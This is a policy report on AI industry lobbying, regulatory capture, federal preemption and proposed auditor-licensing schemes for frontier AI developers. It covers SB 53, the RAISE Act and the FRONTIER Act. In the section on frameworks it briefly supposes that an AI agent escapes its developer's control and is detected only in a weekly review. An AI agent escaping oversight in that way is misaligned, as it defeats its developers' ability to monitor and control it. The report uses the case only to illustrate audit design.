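| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had the better success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. Public First had more success with Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and will enter Congress in January 2027.

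The national swing to the Democrats makes the general election even harder to interpret. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), but the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The spending may still have influenced legislators in ways that election results don't show. A state senator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill to avoid a similar campaign.

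Voters may not realise that a campaign is about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early Leading the Future advertisement for a Texas Republican that praised "promoting American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly. Meta set up its own political group, partly to resist state regulation.

Companies also hire people who know how laws get made. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. That could reflect the aide's connections or simply Microsoft's importance. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. Those staff may improve a badly drafted bill, but one interviewee said that offices with more technical expertise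 are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The interviewees disagreed about how much these practices mattered, and a few examples can't show how common they are.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024, California nearly adopted a much stricter law than the one it has now. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

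OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the most serious risks and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and legislators made several of them in August, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the Attorney General's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

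Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. Anthropic endorsed the final law, which relies on the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with California's rules. The final law allows this to a limited extent for incident reports.

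We can apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture by treating a yearly outside audit of the most expensive models as the public interest. This is a reasonable goal, though critics could reply that hardly any qualified auditors existed in 2024. Legislation clearly shifted away from this goal, since SB 1047 required audits and SB 53 does not. The companies' letters also leave little doubt about what most of them wanted from SB 1047.

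It is much harder to show that the companies caused the veto. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said industry argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, and Newsom's argument about high-risk settings is similar. He may have adopted it from the companies, but some academics made it too. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Records of Newsom's meetings and drafts of his veto message could show which arguments persuaded him.

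The evidence of influence is stronger for the August amendments, because Anthropic asked for specific changes in writing and legislators made several of them within weeks. Whether those changes harmed the public is debatable, since letting the state sue before any harm occurred might have prevented a disaster or might have produced lawsuits over speculative risks.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Bores's bill on frontier AI, in June 2025. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and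 $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended law while calling for a federal one.

The amendments to New York's law moved it towards what industry wanted, but there was also a good reason for them, since developers sell the same models in New York and California and two sets of rules would cost more to follow. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

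New York modeled its law on California's SB 53, so if companies' lobbying had weakened SB 53, New York would have copied some of that weakness even if nobody had lobbied Hochul. Testing for regulatory capture one state at a time is therefore likely to miss some of industry's influence.

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies want federal preemption, arguing that dozens of different state laws will slow them down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this estimate depends on the association's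 own assumptions.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replies in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since many of them concern other matters, such as deepfakes or hiring.

| Date | Proposal | Industry's position | Result |
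|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Industry groups supported it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Industry groups supported it | Congressional leaders gave up |
| December 2025 | An executive order against "onerous" state AI laws | The technology industry welcomed it | Only partly carried out by May 2026 |
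| June 2026 | A draft House bill stopping states from regulating how companies develop models for three years | Two large technology trade groups supported the draft | The sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, with a narrower preemption clause | CCIA wanted a single national standard but was not among the groups a sponsor quoted praising the bill | A sponsor proposed in November to let stronger state laws survive |

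Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the first two defeats of preemption to an unusually broad coalition, including child-safety groups, Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right. All of them objected to blocking state laws without a strong federal replacement. Nathan Leamer, who advocated preemption, ran an organisation financed by Brockman and by Horowitz's investment firm. President Trump endorsed preemption shortly after Leamer visited the White House, which may show influence over the president, but Congress still refused to pass it.

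Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department still had not published the required list of laws to target, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

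Lawsuits may have had more effect in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 AI law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices and that EPIC thinks it removes important safety and testing requirements. The change appears to favor the companies, but the lawsuits may have determined its timing more than the outcome, since Governor Jared Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

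The June 2026 proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Unlike the earlier attempts, it offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed its preemption clause, as did Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First. Carson told MeriTalk that tying state legislators' hands would be "a generational mistake" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

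Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety duties into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would require outside audits and stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

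After the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November. This version would use "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states can require more. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, New York's deadline would survive under a federal floor but not under full preemption.

The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 72 hours but only when someone was hurt, while federal law allowed 15 days but covered every serious incident. Each law would then be stricter in one respect. Congress would have to decide who judges which law is more protective, and companies would have good reason to argue over that judgment in court. Trahan has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte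 has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

For preemption, the public interest can reasonably be defined as keeping each state safety duty on frontier developers until an equally strong federal one replaces it. The industry's intentions are well documented, but Congress has not passed any of the proposals, so federal law has not shifted away from that interest. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is attempted influence, not capture. The case for capture would be stronger if Congress restored full preemption at the companies' request and weakened the federal duties meant to replace the states' laws.

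### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Some critics accuse large AI companies of the opposite strategy: welcoming safety rules because they hurt smaller rivals. This suspicion fits Stigler's theory that industries use regulation to keep out new competitors. Dickinson also cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article on AI safety and regulatory capture, which identifies three features that make AI prone to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

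Rules with fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025%. But SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the same cost would be less than 1% of revenue. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of their 17 interviews.

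The exemption for smaller companies could stop protecting them if a law relied only on model size. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the frontier moves so quickly that a threshold set there today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. Revenue thresholds partly do this, but a fast-growing challenger would still take on new duties just as it became a serious competitor.

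Safety rules could also favour companies that keep their models closed over those that publish the weights. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them or stop users from removing safeguards. A law that required constant monitoring would therefore be easy for OpenAI or Anthropic to obey and nearly impossible for some open developers, even large ones. This gives closed developers a commercial reason to support such a rule, though the rule could still be justified, since an open model without safeguards may be more dangerous.

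Ball also argues that a single government regulator would be a poor choice, for practical and political reasons. He proposes that several private bodies, authorised by government, compete to certify developers. Developers who chose to join would get protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. A company would find it harder to capture several bodies than one, but it could look for the most lenient, as bond issuers did with credit ratings. Ball includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers.

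According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge show in their 2025 paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. In that case, talking about safety helps companies avoid binding rules. This is compatible with what happened in California, where a law built around the companies' own frameworks replaced a bill with compulsory audits.

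Anthropic has spent about $40 million supporting candidates who want stricter regulation. It may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous enough to need it. But Anthropic already writes safety frameworks and pays for testing, so a law requiring both would cost it little and make its rivals spend more. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them.

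Different evidence could help to show which motive matters more.

| Evidence | If companies mainly want weaker rules | If large companies want to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What they ask for on coverage | Higher thresholds, so that fewer models count | Lower thresholds, so that rivals count |
| What they say in private | They oppose duties that they praise in public | They support costly duties in private too |
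| Who bears the cost | The largest developers bear most of it | Smaller or open developers bear most of it |
| What happens to competition | Challengers grow past the threshold as before | Challengers stay below it, sell to larger companies or give up |

The limited evidence on the first two points suggests that most companies want weaker rules. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, which would exempt more models. The researchers also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Anthropic could still be an exception, and its private letters to legislators about particular clauses would be better evidence of that than its donations.

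Evidence on costs and competition will take longer to collect. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Researchers could then compare companies just above and just below the revenue threshold, although very few frontier developers are likely to be near it.

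## Plans to license and assign AI auditors: California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

California's legislators dropped a yearly audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. A year later they passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to be audited. Illinois's SB 315 does require yearly audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide and license some of the auditors. California's laws and the federal bill still let companies choose and pay their auditors, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors made up readings.

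### California's register and its recognised auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under these laws, however, a company that hires no auditor can still assess itself.

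AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Mondaq explains that it applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably cover checking whether a developer follows its safety framework under SB 53, but probably not testing how well a model can hack. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering.

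Registered auditors must avoid any tie to the company that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

The bill's restriction on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit seems to have been weakened in the legislature. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. If that is the only limit, an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

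SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state will recognise auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Under the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if the fees do not depend on the result. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead tells an existing agency to consider standards that others have written.

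On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* and Mondaq give the new dates.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
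| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

SB 813 also gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The phrase is unclear, but according to Mondaq, a court might treat the audit as a mitigating factor. A favourable audit could therefore save a company money, while a critical one could help the plaintiff prove that the company knew about a problem. This may make companies more reluctant to rehire a strict auditor, which would raise r, the chance in the leniency model that an adverse report loses the client.

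### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending. It measures revenue and spending over the previous three years and includes affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
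| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outsider each year to audit whether it did |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

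Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this approach targets the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spares start-ups.

The bill could also exempt a dangerous company from audits if it has few customers. Suppose a start-up has raised $15 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, but has earned only $40 million. The bill would not require it to be audited, because a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Officials could not correct this by regulation, since the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction would also matter if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

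### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review its agents' activity every Friday. An agent escapes on a Monday, and staff discover the escape in that Friday's review. An auditor who checks compliance would report that the developer kept its promise, but an IVO, which must judge whether the framework is adequate, could report that weekly reviews are too slow.

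The compliance auditor would need relevant technical expertise but not a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would be entitled to interview staff and read unredacted records, though the developer could restrict note-taking and copying for security. The developer would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

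An IVO would have to make a harder judgement. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If B is the value of the benefits, p the chance of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a simple version of the test is

B > p × L

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $5 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Current tests probably cannot reliably distinguish these two risks. Honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a lenient one could pass the model by choosing the lower estimate without falsifying any data.

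This test also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more valuable. With benefits of $50 billion, the same model would pass at any risk below 5%. The bill's definition does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer might argue that its own profits do.

### How licensing would work

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, describe its staff's qualifications and show that it is independent of the AI industry. AI companies would be paying the IVOs, which complicates the independence requirement. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding that explain how an IVO could meet it.

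Once a very large developer had hired an IVO, the process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

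If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors in November. A developer that denied an IVO reasonably necessary access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Officials could also challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary could read the hidden passage before deciding whether the redaction was justified.

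The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for reasons that include losing its independence, using obsolete methods or failing to follow its own plan. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is well designed because it gives IVOs a reason to report bad news. Some IVOs might pad their reports with warnings, but a vague warning would not meet the requirement to recommend an adequate remedy.

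The bill also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. Victims could sue only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for this protection, since few organisations would accept the work if a single disaster could bankrupt them. The threat of a billion-dollar lawsuit would also do little to deter a small non-profit that could never pay. But the protection would leave revocation as the main penalty, because the bill's section on IVOs sets fines for developers but not for IVOs.

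The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market for IVOs every year. It would count them, examine whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new ones and assess their independence from the industry. The reviews could alert Congress if companies were all using the same few IVOs, but the office would not check whether the IVOs' reports were accurate.

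### The bill's progress and the case for government review

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan proposed revisions in November, but Congress had not passed the bill by December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the government to review models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he argues outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to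 look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

An AI company could not dismiss the agency for a strict review, so r would be close to zero. Regulatory capture would still be possible if officials hoped for industry jobs or politicians wanted a quick release. The public might also struggle to detect a lenient review if the agency kept its findings secret.

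Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the agency missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in another proposal, because the review constrains developers only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up. If Gottheimer's bill became law, an administration could weaken it without repealing it by underfunding the reviewers.

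### Regulatory markets and the California panel

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from regulatory markets, a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would supervise them instead of writing detailed rules for a technology that changes quickly.

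The FRONTIER Act follows this design closely for the largest developers. SB 813 also provides for recognised private assessors but does not require anyone to use them. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, sponsored SB 813 and welcomed the federal bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement (Fathom, 2026) that a competitive market would work if its verifiers were "accountable for real-world outcomes".

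Hadfield was also one of four outside experts who advised on recommendations that California published on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would go well beyond SB 813 by requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and by having the state set the minimum safety standards.

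CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or lacked expertise. Under the recommendations, the state would also consider having officials assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Because the recommendation is only to consider assignment, a legislator could adopt the licences and say that the state had considered assignment and rejected it. Legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to decide whether to sign them.

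### Whether competing auditors would be lenient

Keller Scholl objects that auditors who compete for AI companies' business will do so by being fast and lenient. A company racing to release its next model has good reason to want both. If two licensed IVOs are equally honest, but one tests for eight weeks and the other for three, the quicker one finds fewer problems because it does less work. If a developer hires the quicker IVO, nobody learns what the slower one would have found.

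Fathom's answer is that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proves unreliable. How well this would work depends partly on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose that losing the licence is the only penalty it fears, and that it has n clients, each worth V in future fees. The penalty P is then n × V. Leaving aside the money saved by doing less work, leniency pays when

r × V > d × n × V

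or, more simply, when r ÷ n > d. Suppose r is 0.5. An IVO with one client does better by being honest only if the chance of exposure, d, is above 50%. With five clients, d needs to be only above 10%, because leniency towards one client puts the fees from all five at risk.

This suggests that a few large IVOs would be more honest than many small ones. But if one IVO assessed every major developer, the government might be reluctant to revoke its licence, since nobody else could do the work. Governments have been similarly unwilling to destroy another large accounting firm.

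Revoking an IVO's license also requires evidence of failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could operate for years before one exposed it. The FRONTIER Act does not require the government to wait for a disaster, but officials would need some other way to discover that a developer's safeguards were inadequate.

The table applies the leniency model to each plan.

| Plan | r, the chance that an adverse report loses the client | V, the value of the client's future fees | d, the chance of exposure | P, the penalty |
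|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | Unchanged, or higher if companies want clean audits for court | Slightly lower, because of limits on other ties | Slightly higher, because the public can complain and auditors must keep records | Higher, because an auditor can lose its registration or IVO status |
| A yearly audit duty like Illinois's, taken alone | Unchanged | Higher, because the company needs an audit every year | Unchanged | Unchanged |
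| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Unchanged | Higher, for the same reason | Higher, because the developer must publish a redacted report | Little changed, because the auditor needs no licence |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Unchanged | Higher, because assessment is continuous | Higher, if officials order further assessments | Higher through revocation, but limited by immunity from lawsuits |
| California panel: licences and state assignment | About zero, if the state adopts assignment | No longer a reason for leniency if r is zero | Depends on the rules the state writes | Higher, through revocation |
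| Gottheimer's government review | About zero | No fees, though staff may hope for industry jobs | Low, if the findings stay secret | No licence to lose |

Requiring audits does not by itself make auditors more honest. It may increase their temptation to be lenient, because every developer becomes a regular customer.

### The shortage of assessors

A licensing system could also fail because too few organisations qualify. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a system of bridge inspections with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait, where the shortage could stop a company as effectively as a ban. The article accepts that the bill exempts small companies from the IVO requirement and that its sponsors anticipated the problem, but doubts that the market will grow quickly enough.

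The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the IVO provisions do not require a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model. A slow IVO would therefore delay a report but not necessarily the model's release. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of its work to specialists, though the IVO remains responsible for the result. An IVO with few biologists could hire an organisation like SecureBio to test a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

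The bill also delays the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. This gives the market time to grow, but it creates two problems. Officials who opposed the law could prevent the duty from ever starting by licensing nobody. And if the government licensed only one IVO, every very large developer would have to hire an IVO a year later, even if that one had no room for them all. The bill's section on IVOs has no exception for a developer that searches and finds no evaluator, as the EU's Code of Practice does, so a developer might face fines through no fault of its own. The government might then come under pressure to license weaker assessors.

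An early version of California's SB 53 delayed its yearly audits to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But auditors have little reason to hire and train staff for work that nobody is required to buy, so a fixed starting date for mandatory audits would give them more reason to invest than a voluntary scheme does.

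The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than building a private market from nothing, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. However, such a system would need far more money than the American testing centre has.

### Assignment, pooled funding and back-checks

State assignment answers Scholl's objection most directly, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by choosing it again. But an auditor would still want to stay on good terms with a company that controlled its access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment would therefore work best alongside a legal right to access like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

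A pooled fund to pay for audits would achieve little if developers still chose their own auditors, because an auditor that lost a client would lose that client's share of the pool. Assigning auditors to developers could work even if each developer paid its own bill, as long as the state fixed the fee. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would both pay auditors and assign them.

A fund could also pay for computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An investigator with its own money could more easily check whether another company's model reached the same conclusions.

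The California recommendations include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would support CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than audits. The surcharge might slightly discourage companies from buying more auditing than the law required.

Back-checks would help with any of these systems. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, it does not set a share of assessments to re-check. It also does not require a different IVO to do the work. A state that assigned auditors could also give more work to those whose findings were confirmed, which would preserve some of the competition that Scholl fears assignment would destroy.

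With only a few IVOs, it would also be hard to find a neutral organisation to do the checking. An IVO might exaggerate a competitor's mistakes to win its clients. Two IVOs that regularly checked each other might become lenient, since each would expect the other to check its work next. A government team could do the back-checks instead. It would need the skill to test frontier models, but far fewer staff than if it did every assessment itself.
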